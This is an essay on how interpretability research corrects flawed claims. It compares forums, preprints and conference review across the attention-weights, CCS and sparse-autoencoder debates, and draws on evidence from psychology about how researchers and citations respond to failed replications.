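| Channel | Checks before release | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's site for interpretability research | Whatever the company's researchers arrange | Outsiders reply elsewhere |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums | Comments on drafts, if the writer asks | Public comments, votes, curation by moderators, a yearly review |
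| Personal blogs and social media | None required | Whatever readers post |
| arXiv, the main site for preprints | Moderators screen for topic and form, not correctness | Authors can post new versions |
| Reviewed conferences | Volunteers read the paper over several weeks | Few formal routes for correction |

A forum post can get more scrutiny before release than the table suggests. Before Roger published his critique of CCS, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, two people commented on drafts, and Burns and his co-author Haotian Ye answered many of his questions. That is probably more contact than a conference reviewer has with a paper's authors. But Roger chose to do this, and the forum didn't require it.

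*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, describes how conference review is limited too. Reviewers are unpaid, and many review only because the conference requires it of people who submit papers. They have a few weeks, but in the experience of Schaeffer and colleagues, finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes much longer. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, ten times as many as less than a decade before. After acceptance, the large machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, and they cannot make its authors withdraw it. They also generally offer no way to attach a correction.

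The language-processing conferences where researchers argued over attention are a partial exception. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three of these conferences in 2024 and 2025, notes that their shared archive accepts errata. But an erratum is better suited to correcting an invented reference than to settling a dispute over what counts as an explanation.

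### What the forums made faster

Publishing on a blog most obviously saves time by skipping the wait for review. Roger posted his experiments in mid-March 2023, about seven weeks before the CCS paper was presented at ICLR, so anyone who first heard of the method at the conference could already have read about its 20 interchangeable directions. A preprint skips the same wait, as it did for Heap and colleagues' result on random networks. Any further advantage of a forum would have to come from the comments and from posts that people wouldn't write up as papers.

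Emmons's post of May 2023 reinterpreted published numbers, which a conference would probably have found too thin for a paper, however much the post changed some readers' minds. Personal blogs also allow criticism that is hard to publish formally. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote on his blog that InstaHide's inventors made no falsifiable claims about their privacy method. They called it private without defining the term, so nobody could write a paper claiming to have broken it. Interpretability has a similar problem when researchers say that a method finds a model's concepts, since nobody has a list of those concepts to check the results against.

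Authors and critics can also answer each other within days, which is how Marks and Shah settled the "banana" dispute in just over two weeks. The exchange under Roger's post corrected some of the criticism as well. Roger had concluded that his 20 good directions did not come from redundancy in the data, because deleting a single direction left linear probes no better than chance. One reader answered with a counterexample. Suppose every coordinate of an activation is a copy of the same number X plus a little noise:

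x_i = X + ε_i, for i = 1, …, n.

Each coordinate alone predicts X almost perfectly, so there are n good directions at right angles. But subtracting the average of the coordinates from each one leaves only noise, so deleting the direction of that average removes all the information about X. Both of Roger's findings are therefore expected if the data are highly redundant. Roger replied that redundancy depends on the definition and that he hadn't chosen a generous one.

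Another reader built artificial points with two useful dimensions, deleted the direction between the two class averages, and could no longer classify the points with a straight line. The reader suspected that Roger had measured a fact about linear algebra, and Roger agreed that nothing in the result was specific to neural networks. Burns had taken the deletion result as a sign that the model has only one truth-like feature, but the artificial points gave the same result with two useful dimensions.

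Yearly reviews work much more slowly. The LessWrong Review asks members each year which older posts have held up, and the site features about fifty winners. A post from March 2023 became eligible only at the end of 2024, so the review can't be where a mistake is first caught. It can direct readers from a claim to its rebuttal, and the forum's list of links to Roger's post includes two examples. On 15 January 2024, the date of the review that called the CCS results somewhat overstated, a comment under Burns's companion post linked to Roger's critique. On 7 January 2025, a comment under Emmons's post did the same. Conferences offer nothing equivalent, and Schaeffer and colleagues want them to start linking critiques to the papers they criticise.

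Forum moderators can also give a negative result an audience. One moderator added Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on SAEs to the site's list of recommended posts, explaining in the comments that it combined negative results with a change of direction and seemed well calibrated about how large that change should be. The moderator would have recommended it even without the change of direction. Schaeffer and colleagues say reviewers are often less welcoming, because a reviewer who doesn't care about the original paper won't care that it is wrong. They mention one researcher who had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers after sending a critique to a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies.

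### What the forums made slower

Blog posts can spread a claim as fast as a correction. Roger wrote that people had often "got a bit carried away" with the approximate takeaway from the CCS experiments, and Burns's post on the Alignment Forum was part of the cause. Its diagram showed one probe direction, although the paper had trained a separate probe for each dataset, so a reader could easily think that a single probe had worked everywhere. Roger later found that a single probe did work about as well, so the impression was roughly correct, but the paper hadn't tested it. Similarly, Kantamneni and Engels recommended SAE probes in a sprint report and withdrew the recommendation about four months later.

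Peer review would not necessarily have stopped these claims. CCS passed review with a figure of training data that wasn't labeled as such in its caption. Schaeffer and colleagues list reviewed papers whose main claims other researchers have publicly contested, including two that won awards at ICML. One of the winners claimed that a way of compressing training data also protects privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that a proof in the paper assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to establish. The list isn't neutral evidence, since Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote the criticism in three of their five main examples, but it does show that a reviewed claim can also spread widely before anyone examines it closely.

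Forums do worse at reaching people who don't read them. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. That comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because not everyone who cites an influential paper needs to know about its critics. The critique had also appeared in a reviewed online journal, so a lack of review doesn't explain why so few people cite it.

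Readers can also miss corrections within a forum. Roger's post still contains the sentence about redundancy, and a reader who stops before the comments won't learn that he qualified it. The thread also contains no results for two tests that people discussed there. Burns suggested splitting the texts into two clusters by the answers CCS gives, then testing whether the line between the cluster averages is a better truth direction. Someone else asked whether combining all 20 probes would beat the best one, and two people gave opposite predictions.

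*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) makes a similar complaint about papers. Authors can retract a published paper or issue a brief erratum that later readers may miss, but they have no standard way to mark that one part has changed and why. This can be simple on a blog. Kantamneni and Engels put the reversal at the top of their old post, so anyone who follows an old link now sees the correction first.

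Some results are never published prominently. The commenter who recalled a 2023 project under DeepMind's March 2025 post had worked on it at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Besides finding that a simple difference of averages performed well, his group had found that linear probes classified very well but mostly fitted spurious correlations, and that their directions were no use for steering the model or removing a concept. Unsupervised methods such as PCA were worse at prediction but still quite good for steering. All this "only got published as Figure 12" of a longer paper on reading and controlling model representations, and the commenter thought a separate paper might have helped.

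It's less clear that a blog would have brought these results more attention. The commenter linked to a forum post about the experiments, so the group had used both channels and neither had brought much. The group had no SAEs to test, so at most it could have helped other researchers recognise a strong baseline when they started steering with SAEs, rather than later. The commenter probably wouldn't have raised the old results without DeepMind's post, so negative-result posts can be valuable for bringing out earlier work as well as for their own findings.

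Other criticism stays private even among people who post often. Marks was disappointed by the tasks interpretability researchers chose to test their methods, and admitted he had been leaving such thoughts in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. He never documented this outside Twitter because he thought the research community wouldn't value a publication about it.

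The comments under the DeepMind post also show how little an open thread filters. Alongside Marks and members of DeepMind's team, one person promoted an unrelated project for structuring human debates with a chatbot, and another linked to his own work on a different approach. One critic objected at length to the post's new training recipe, then noticed that the post had already made the same objection in a passage he had skipped because its heading was "Conclusions". He corrected himself, so the mistake did little harm, but a newcomer has to sort through all these comments without help.

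### The dates compared

The attention debate and the CCS debate each started from a paper with a clear date, so one can compare how long the replies took:

| Reply | To Jain and Wallace's paper (February 2019) | To the CCS paper (December 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| First written objection | Blog post on Medium, within six months | Forum post, within the month |
| First experiments in reply | Preprint, after six months | Forum post, after three months |
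| Proofs or controlled tests of the central claim | The same preprint | Preprint, after twelve months |

The forum was quicker for the early objections. Roger took half as long as Wiegreffe and Pinter, though he mostly reran an existing method on models that were already trained, while they trained many new ones. The order was reversed for the most thorough reply, since publishing on a forum doesn't shorten the experiments. Farquhar and colleagues took a year to publish their theorems and distractor experiments, twice as long as Wiegreffe and Pinter took for their four tests.

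Conference review had little effect on either debate because people responded to the early versions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply appeared at a conference in November 2019, nine months after the paper it answered, but Jain and Wallace had already revised their paper after the blog post. The attention debate therefore also took place partly on blogs, which weakens any comparison between a "blog" case and a "reviewed" case. Two cases would prove little even if they differed clearly in this respect.

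Conjecture and Anthropic both presented SAEs on blogs first, but this didn't produce early negative results. Outsiders could have posted downstream tests that SAEs had failed at any time, yet the first ones that Kantamneni and colleagues knew of date from 2024.

### Do reviewed papers cite the critiques?

The forum lists 14 links to Roger's critique up to January 2025, all from posts, comments or a podcast transcript on the forum. The list only tracks links within the forums, so it shows when forum members came back to the post but not whether academics cited it. After a weekly digest linked to it in March 2023, the next link came in August. Six of the 14 links are from comments in which people brought up the post in other discussions between November 2023 and January 2025.

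Reviewed papers do cite informal work when they build on it. In their list of eight SAE designs, Kantamneni and colleagues cite Anthropic's site for the first design and an update to it, and a LessWrong post for the Matryoshka design. They also tested and corrected an unreviewed claim from the October 2024 note on Anthropic's site.

It is harder to tell how often reviewed papers cite forum critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues cite tweets and blog posts as evidence, but their paper is about such critiques, so it isn't typical. In one case, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a reviewed source but not its forum counterpart, the DeepMind announcement. Bibal and colleagues found that even the reviewed papers on attention often failed to cite each other, so a missing citation may have nothing to do with where the critique appeared. Answering the question properly would require counting how many of the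 papers that cite CCS after March 2023 also cite Roger, Emmons, or Farquhar and colleagues. If reviewed papers cited Farquhar's preprint far more often than the two forum posts, that would be some evidence that the place of publication matters, though the preprint's stronger evidence could also explain the difference.

### Too few negative results

In February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with downstream tasks. They knew of two, which found that SAE latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information (Chaudhary and Geiger) and that SAEs were less effective than baselines for unlearning (Farrell and colleagues). They also listed three positive studies, which used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, find undesirable features in a model trained on human preferences,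 and stop a model from writing a certain code pattern. Each positive study examined a single example, and the baselines varied in quality.

Three successes and two failures would suggest that SAEs usually help, but only if researchers were equally likely to publish both. Suppose they publish every success but only one failure in six. The two published failures would then represent twelve, and the true success rate would be 3 out of 15, or 20%, instead of 60%. The one-in-six figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but it shows how a small number of unpublished failures can reverse the conclusion when there are so few studies.

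The alternative explanation is that hardly anyone had run the tests. DeepMind's later account of its own work in 2024 supports this, since the team says it should have tried SAEs on concrete tasks much sooner. Probably some researchers hadn't run the tests and others had left their failures unpublished. A new place to publish would directly address only the unpublished failures, though it might also encourage researchers to run more tests if they knew that a failure would count as a publication.

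### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues released their proposal as a preprint in June 2025, and NeurIPS accepted it to its position paper track that year. They want the main machine learning conferences to review critiques separately from ordinary papers, by standards suited to critiques, and to link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. The criticised researchers would take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible while the interpretation of it is misleading.

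In three interpretability cases, the critics mostly disputed what the results meant. Roger largely reproduced the accuracy of CCS on the models he tried, Emmons accepted the published numbers, and Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced Jain and Wallace's weak correlations. A track limited to reproducing the numbers would have recorded several successes and missed the critics' main objections.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer several objections to their plan. One is that good refutations already get into the main track, and a few do, including one that won an award. Another is that people will submit petty or hostile papers, but the proposal would reject those that merely quibble over details or credit. Refutations can also be wrong. They cite researchers who criticised a defence against adversarial attacks, then had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Review might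 catch such errors, but Schaeffer and colleagues give no evidence that it would do better than the public threads that corrected Roger. They acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence on post-publication critiques is scarce.

Li (2025) takes up the idea for statistics in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, pointing to what he considers critical errors in the proofs of two published papers. He agrees that reforming review itself is probably impractical, but despite his title he suggests creating the track on arXiv rather than in a journal. That would be easier to set up than a conference track, but it would lack the prestige of a large conference and the formal link to the original paper, which were much of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted.

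NeurIPS (2026) made some room for negative results in April, when it announced that authors could label main-track papers "Negative Results", one of five types of contribution. Reviewers use the same form as for other papers but apply the criteria differently. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, a negative result must rest on deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment failed, change how people approach an important question, and contradict a widely held view. Authors do not have to propose a fix. NeurIPS points authors to its separate track for evaluations and datasets if their negative results come mainly from empirical evaluation, which would include most of the SAE studies.

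The requirement that results be surprising makes sense for a conference with limited space, but evidence also accumulates through studies that confirm earlier results. The first careful study to find that SAEs underperform linear probes would have qualified easily in early 2025. A fourth study with different models and independently trained SAEs would surprise fewer people, though it could be as useful as the first for deciding whether the failures share a common cause. If reviewers apply the rule strictly, confirmations of a negative result will still have to go to blogs, workshops or journals.

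NeurIPS has also made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track at its December 2026 conference, as the organisers announced in *MLRC 2026*. This will be the ninth year of the challenge, which began at ICLR 2018 as an invitation to pick a paper and try to reproduce it, with students doing much of the work. The organisers want failures to reproduce as much as confirmations. They also want studies that test whether a finding holds in new settings, which would include experiments like Roger's test of CCS with altered endings.

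The NeurIPS arrangement is still not the track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the papers stay in that journal's proceedings, outside those of NeurIPS. The studies must also concern papers published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences or journals. That rules out the 2019 attention papers and the CCS paper, which ICLR published in 2023. Anthropic's SAE papers of 2023 and 2024 would be ineligible even if they were newer, because the company published them on its own site.

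## Why did the three corrections run at different speeds?

Blogs and preprints played a part in all three episodes, so where the work was published can't explain much of the difference in speed. The table gives the dated events for each episode and the lags between them. A dagger (†) marks a date that depends on judgement.

| | Attention weights | CCS | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 2016† | December 2022 | September 2023† |
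| First public result against it | February 2019 | March 2023 | March 2024† |
| Acknowledgement by proponents | August 2019† | March 2023† | December 2024† |
| Change in a team's priorities | None announced | December 2023† | March 2025 |
| Outside use since then | Continues, with uneven knowledge of the criticism | Small; a few groups try to repair it | Continues; at least as many papers as before |
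| Lag: claim to first result | 26–37 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Lag: first result to acknowledgement | 6 months | 0 months | 9 months |
| Lag: first result to change in priorities | None to date | 9 months | 12 months |

The attention dates are the least precise, because the idea that attention weights explain a model's output has no clear start date. The table starts from 2016, when one group stated the idea outright. The lag is 26 months if that was in December and 37 if it was in January. Counted from the heat maps that Bahdanau and colleagues drew in 2014, the lag is 50 to 61 months. Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose reply counts here as the acknowledgement, defended attention but did not originate the claim. If Wallace counts as a proponent because of his own 2016 paper, the lag is zero.

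Burns accepted part of the criticism of CCS in the comments under Roger's post but continued to dispute the rest. The change in priorities refers to Google DeepMind researchers' announcement that they no longer expected CCS to be directly useful. They hadn't invented the method, and they probably lost confidence in it some time before the announcement.

SAEs leave the most room for choice about when to start counting. Starting from Conjecture's December 2022 report adds nine months to the first lag. The March 2024 forum posts exposed flaws in SAEs themselves, so someone who counts only failures on downstream tasks would start later. The latest reasonable start is February 2025, when Kantamneni and colleagues released their comparison on 113 datasets, one month before DeepMind's team changed its priorities. Depending on the starting date, researchers reacted to bad news about SAEs either more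 slowly than to bad news about CCS or much faster.

Only the first lag keeps the same order under all these choices. It is always shortest for CCS, and it is never shorter for attention than for SAEs. An explanation therefore has to account mainly for how long it took before anyone ran a damaging test and how long outsiders kept using the method afterwards.

### Explanations and the episodes they fit

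The amount of work each test required explains the speed of the CCS correction well. Emmons needed only numbers that were already in the paper, and Roger reran the method on existing models. It also fits SAEs, because researchers who wanted good ones for a large model had to spend a lot of compute training them until Google DeepMind released its collection in July 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues published their results with those SAEs seven months later. But it doesn't explain the timing for attention. Jain and Wallace trained small classifiers and compared their attention weights with measures that already existed, so someone who doubted the claim enough could have run much the same tests in 2016.

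The precision of the claim explains the difference in speed somewhat better. The CCS paper gave accuracies on ten datasets and a reason why the method worked, so Farquhar and colleagues could challenge that reason with a short proof. In the attention papers, "explanation" had no agreed meaning, and Jacovi and Goldberg were still separating its meanings in 2020. For SAEs, Smith and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the "true concepts" that SAEs should capture exist, so no experiment could show that an SAE had missed them. They got a clear answer only after they restated the hope for SAEs as a claim about performance on a task. Hindsight weakens this explanation, because a claim looks precise once someone has refuted it. Jain and Wallace also derived two testable predictions from a vague claim.

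Heavy investment did not consistently slow people down. Attention had the longest first lag, even though the weights come with the model and nobody had invested much in them. DeepMind's team had invested heavily in SAEs but was the first large team to step back. Investment may still have delayed the team's first serious test. It may also have made the team's turn sharper, because so much of the work went through a few people. The blogger agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and to the number of keen young researchers he mentored. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels did their probing work under him in the MATS training programme.

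All three methods had a simpler replacement, and it mattered most for SAEs. People who wanted to detect a known concept could switch to linear probes, which Smith and colleagues found took little compute and worked surprisingly well. People who wanted to discover unknown concepts had nothing as convenient, and many of them kept using SAEs. Replacements explain less about CCS, because PCA could replace only its loss function, and researchers gave up on CCS even though they had no other way to find a model's knowledge without labels. They explain least about attention, since gradients were available before the dispute began and many users never switched. Unlike a heat map of the attention weights, a gradient needs an extra computation.

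In all three episodes, some of the critics had been proponents or at least sympathetic. Wallace had promoted attention as a source of interpretability, the DeepMind researchers had been keen to apply CCS, and Roger called the research direction behind CCS "interesting and promising". This shared sympathy can't explain why the speeds differed. It might explain why the acknowledgements came within a year, but testing that would require an episode where all the critics were hostile outsiders.

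The number of users outside the core group best matches what happened after the criticism. Attention had users all over language processing and medicine, and people kept using its heat maps. CCS had few outside users, and some of them started from its weaknesses. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in their 2023 workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, were already studying why CCS does badly on models like GPT-J. EleutherAI's project page still describes the group as "currently" building on CCS, but the page is undated, so it can't show when, or whether, the group stopped. The early criticism may also have kept the number of CCS users low, since serious doubts came within three months, before many people had built on it. Having many users didn't lead to an earlier first test, since attention had the most users and went longest before its first test.

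Paul von Hippel, in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, suggests another explanation, which is that a false result is rejected faster when someone needs it to work. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Germany's most eminent chemists, announced that he had made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and offered the process to BASF for a million marks. BASF gave it to a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, who couldn't get it to work and eventually found that the nitrogen in the ammonia came from a contaminant in the iron catalyst. BASF wanted to make fertiliser, so a process that didn't work was useless to it, whatever Ostwald's reputation. Von Hippel explains the quick rejection of cold fusion in 1989 in the same way. Within six months, critics had pointed out inconsistencies and several laboratories had reported failures to replicate it.

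Von Hippel's reasoning implies that a claim gets checked when someone needs it to be true. DeepMind's researchers wanted to build a deception detector out of CCS but found that they couldn't. They tested SAEs when they started asking for practical results. A misleading heat map, by contrast, causes no visible failure for the person who trusts it. The explanation loosely fits all three episodes, but von Hippel argues from a handful of stories, and one of them is a counterexample. Fritz Haber spent years on a process for extracting gold from seawater before he discovered in 1923 that the water held less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he had expected from published estimates.

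With only three episodes and seven candidate explanations, at least one explanation was likely to fit by luck. Three episodes can be ordered in six ways, so an explanation that ranked them at random would match the observed order one time in six. The chance that at least one of seven independent random rankings matches is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%. The seven explanations overlap, which changes the figure somewhat. The episodes were also chosen because they became famous. These episodes can suggest causes to look for in a larger sample, but they cannot establish that any of these factors sped up or delayed a correction.

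### Dropping a claim, narrowing it and moving on

Researchers largely dropped the main claim behind CCS, but the DeepMind researchers were less sure that other consistency-based methods would also fail.

Attention researchers mostly narrowed their claims. They went from saying that attention weights explain an output to saying that the weights are informative in some tasks, or that they show what one component does across many texts. Many SAE researchers similarly gave up on a complete list of concepts but kept using SAEs for discovery. Outsiders can easily mistake this for stubbornness because the same people keep publishing with the same method.

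A team can also move to another problem without changing its opinion of the old one much. Smith and colleagues could imagine coming back to SAEs. Lee Sharkey's group is a harder case because it kept its goal but changed its mind about the tool. Sharkey had co-written the first report on SAEs, but according to agarriga, his group gave up on them for theoretical reasons, to do with how models represent concepts, and started breaking down a model's weights instead.

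It helps to consider confidence in each of the original claims separately. Smith and colleagues became much less confident that SAEs would transform the field, but their confidence that SAEs are sometimes useful may hardly have changed. A single number for "confidence in SAEs" would average the two and be inaccurate for both.

### Did any of the updates go too far?

Agarriga, who considers the turn against SAEs an overcorrection, writes that DeepMind's team was "stopping work on them" and switching to probes. But the team had said it was deprioritising fundamental research for the moment and keeping SAEs as a tool. If a reader sympathetic to SAEs remembered the announcement as stronger than it was, less sympathetic readers probably did too, so exaggerated accounts of it may have caused some of the overcorrection.

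The announcement went beyond its evidence in one place. Smith and colleagues had tested only SAEs, but they extended their pessimism to related techniques, including transcoders and crosscoders (SAEs trained on several models or layers at once). They wrote that none of these was likely to be a game-changer any time soon, "and plausibly never will be". By December the team was listing a discovery made with cross-layer transcoders among the successes of sparse methods. That doesn't refute the prediction, since a method can have successes without transforming a field, but it suggests that the SAE result should have lowered confidence in transcoders less than in SAEs.

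Some evidence may have been counted against SAEs when it was really about how they were scored. Experiments on random networks by Heap and colleagues became one of the standard reasons for doubting SAEs. Agarriga argues that they more likely show how poor automated interpretability is, and the paper's later title is closer to his reading. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues opened a paper by mentioning "a growing number of negative results in downstream tasks", but results about a score should be counted separately from results about a method.

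CCS had a milder version of the problem. One reviewer lost most of their hope for the loss function after Emmons's post, although the success of PCA was only weak evidence against using logical properties. The theorems by Farquhar and colleagues were a much better reason to give up. In the attention debate, Jain and Wallace didn't test large transformers, so anyone who changed their mind about those models because of the paper's title went beyond its evidence.

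### What psychologists do when a replication fails

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, recruited 1,096 psychologists to measure changes of mind directly. Each read summaries of published experiments, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (larger than 0.1 standard deviations). Between a year and eighteen months later, after large groups of laboratories had repeated the experiments, the participants read the new results and answered again.

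McDiarmid calculated how far Bayes' rule would have moved them. The calculation treats a participant's first estimate as a bell curve with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the replication as a second one with mean m₁ and standard error s₁. The combined estimate is

(m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²),

so the more precise of the two counts for more. Take a participant who expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1. If the replication finds 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, that participant should end up only 27% sure.

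| What the replication called for | Confidence before | Confidence after | Confidence according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists updated in the right direction, but only about 60% as far as the model did when the evidence went against an effect and about 40% as far when it supported one. The model assumes that the replication tests exactly the same effect as the original, which is never quite true. But even the participants who rated the replication highest for quality and similarity ended at about 17%, where the model gave 4%. The gap would disappear only if the participants' initial estimates were about 2.75 times as precise as McDiarmid inferred from their answers.

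McDiarmid also asked how much each participant cared about the original finding being right. When the evidence went against a finding, people with a larger stake in it lowered their confidence more. Among people who had started out equally confident, those with a larger stake ended only very slightly more confident. This agrees with the SAE episode, where heavy investment did not stop DeepMind's team from stepping back from SAEs. But participants may have guessed what the study was about and tried to look open-minded, and changing a survey answer is easier than cancelling a project.

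People who run the experiments themselves may overreact. Among 214 scientists who contributed to multi-laboratory replications, belief in an effect fell sharply when the result was not statistically significant, and the size of the measured effect made little difference. DeepMind's team got its negative result from its own test, so it may be more like these scientists than like McDiarmid's readers.

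Published papers changed much less than survey answers. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, followed five original psychology studies after replications with 23 to 211 times as many participants had found almost nothing. The best known are a 1988 study which claimed that facial expressions affect how amusing people find cartoons, and a 1998 study which claimed that self-control is a resource that runs out. They sorted the citations by whether the citing paper used the study to support the effect:

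| Original study | Favourable citations before | Favourable citations after | Citing papers that mention the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (1988) | 88% | 78% | 13%, rising to 41% |
| Self-control (1998) | 79% | 77% | about 20% throughout |

Across all five studies, 60 papers cited both the original and the replication and still treated the original favourably. Only about half of them gave any argument for this. Of the 58 arguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected, 45 were that the replication had differed in some important way. Only three of the 45 articles that offered arguments had an original author among their writers, so the defence came mostly from other people.

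The number of users explains these cases only partly. The self-control study had nearly 2,000 citations, and few of the papers that cited it mentioned the replication. A smaller study of the same effect had 36 citations, and more than 88% of the later papers that cited it mentioned the replication. A small community may find it easier to keep up with its own research, but that share never exceeded 50% for two other studies with 54 and 57 citations. The replication had also used a modified version of the smaller study's method, which made it harder to overlook.

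Studies of larger samples found small effects. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 replications and found little change in how often other researchers cited the originals. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the papers citing the originals also cited the replications. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* compared the citations of papers in 228 failed replications with their expected path and estimated a 14% drop, from 24.1 to 20.8 citations a year, that grew over time. The three results are compatible because an effect of this size is easy to miss in a sample of 95 or 98.

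In Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’*, Paul Connor, a co-author of the 228-paper study, says the most plausible reason for the gradual decline in citations is that news of a failed replication spreads slowly. News of retractions seems to spread faster. Matt Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, reports that scientists rapidly stop citing retracted papers and also become warier of papers on similar topics. The evidence is mixed, since Hardwicke and colleagues cite two studies in which retracted articles continued to be cited favourably. A retraction is at least an official signal that is hard to misread, and interpretability has no equivalent for a method that works less well than people hoped.

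### What carries over to interpretability

The first lags look less unusual next to psychology. In the cases that Hardwicke and colleagues studied, large replications came 18, 27 and 30 months after the three newer experiments, about the same as the lag between attention and Jain and Wallace. They came 18 years after the 1998 study and 28 years after the 1988 study. These dates refer to a big multi-laboratory project and leave out smaller criticisms that may have come earlier, so they exaggerate the contrast with the three-month lag for CCS. But testing a result does take more work in psychology. Some of the replications needed 36 data-collection sites and thousands of participants, while a couple of people with access to an open model can test an interpretability method in weeks, so a delay of years in interpretability needs another explanation.

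The slow change in citations probably carries over at least to attention, which has a large, scattered readership like that of the psychology papers. A similar change would be hard to detect for SAEs, because growth in the literature after 2024 could easily hide a 14% decline.

"The replication was different" is also a better excuse in interpretability than in psychology. A psychological effect is supposed to be the same across laboratories. An SAE from 2026 differs from one trained in 2024 because it includes changes meant to fix known flaws, so someone who sets aside an old negative result may be reasoning well. But researchers can use the same argument to defend a method indefinitely, because there is always a newer version that nobody has tested.

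Interpretability researchers could easily use McDiarmid's method. Some participants read the plan for a replication before anyone had results and said how confident they would be after each of six possible outcomes. When the evidence went against an effect, the confidence they had predicted averaged 31%, and the confidence they later reported averaged 28%. The DeepMind poll on CCS recorded what five researchers believed after their experiments but not before, so we can't tell how much they changed their minds. A team about to compare a new method with a linear probe could record its confidence before and after the experiments with an afternoon's work.
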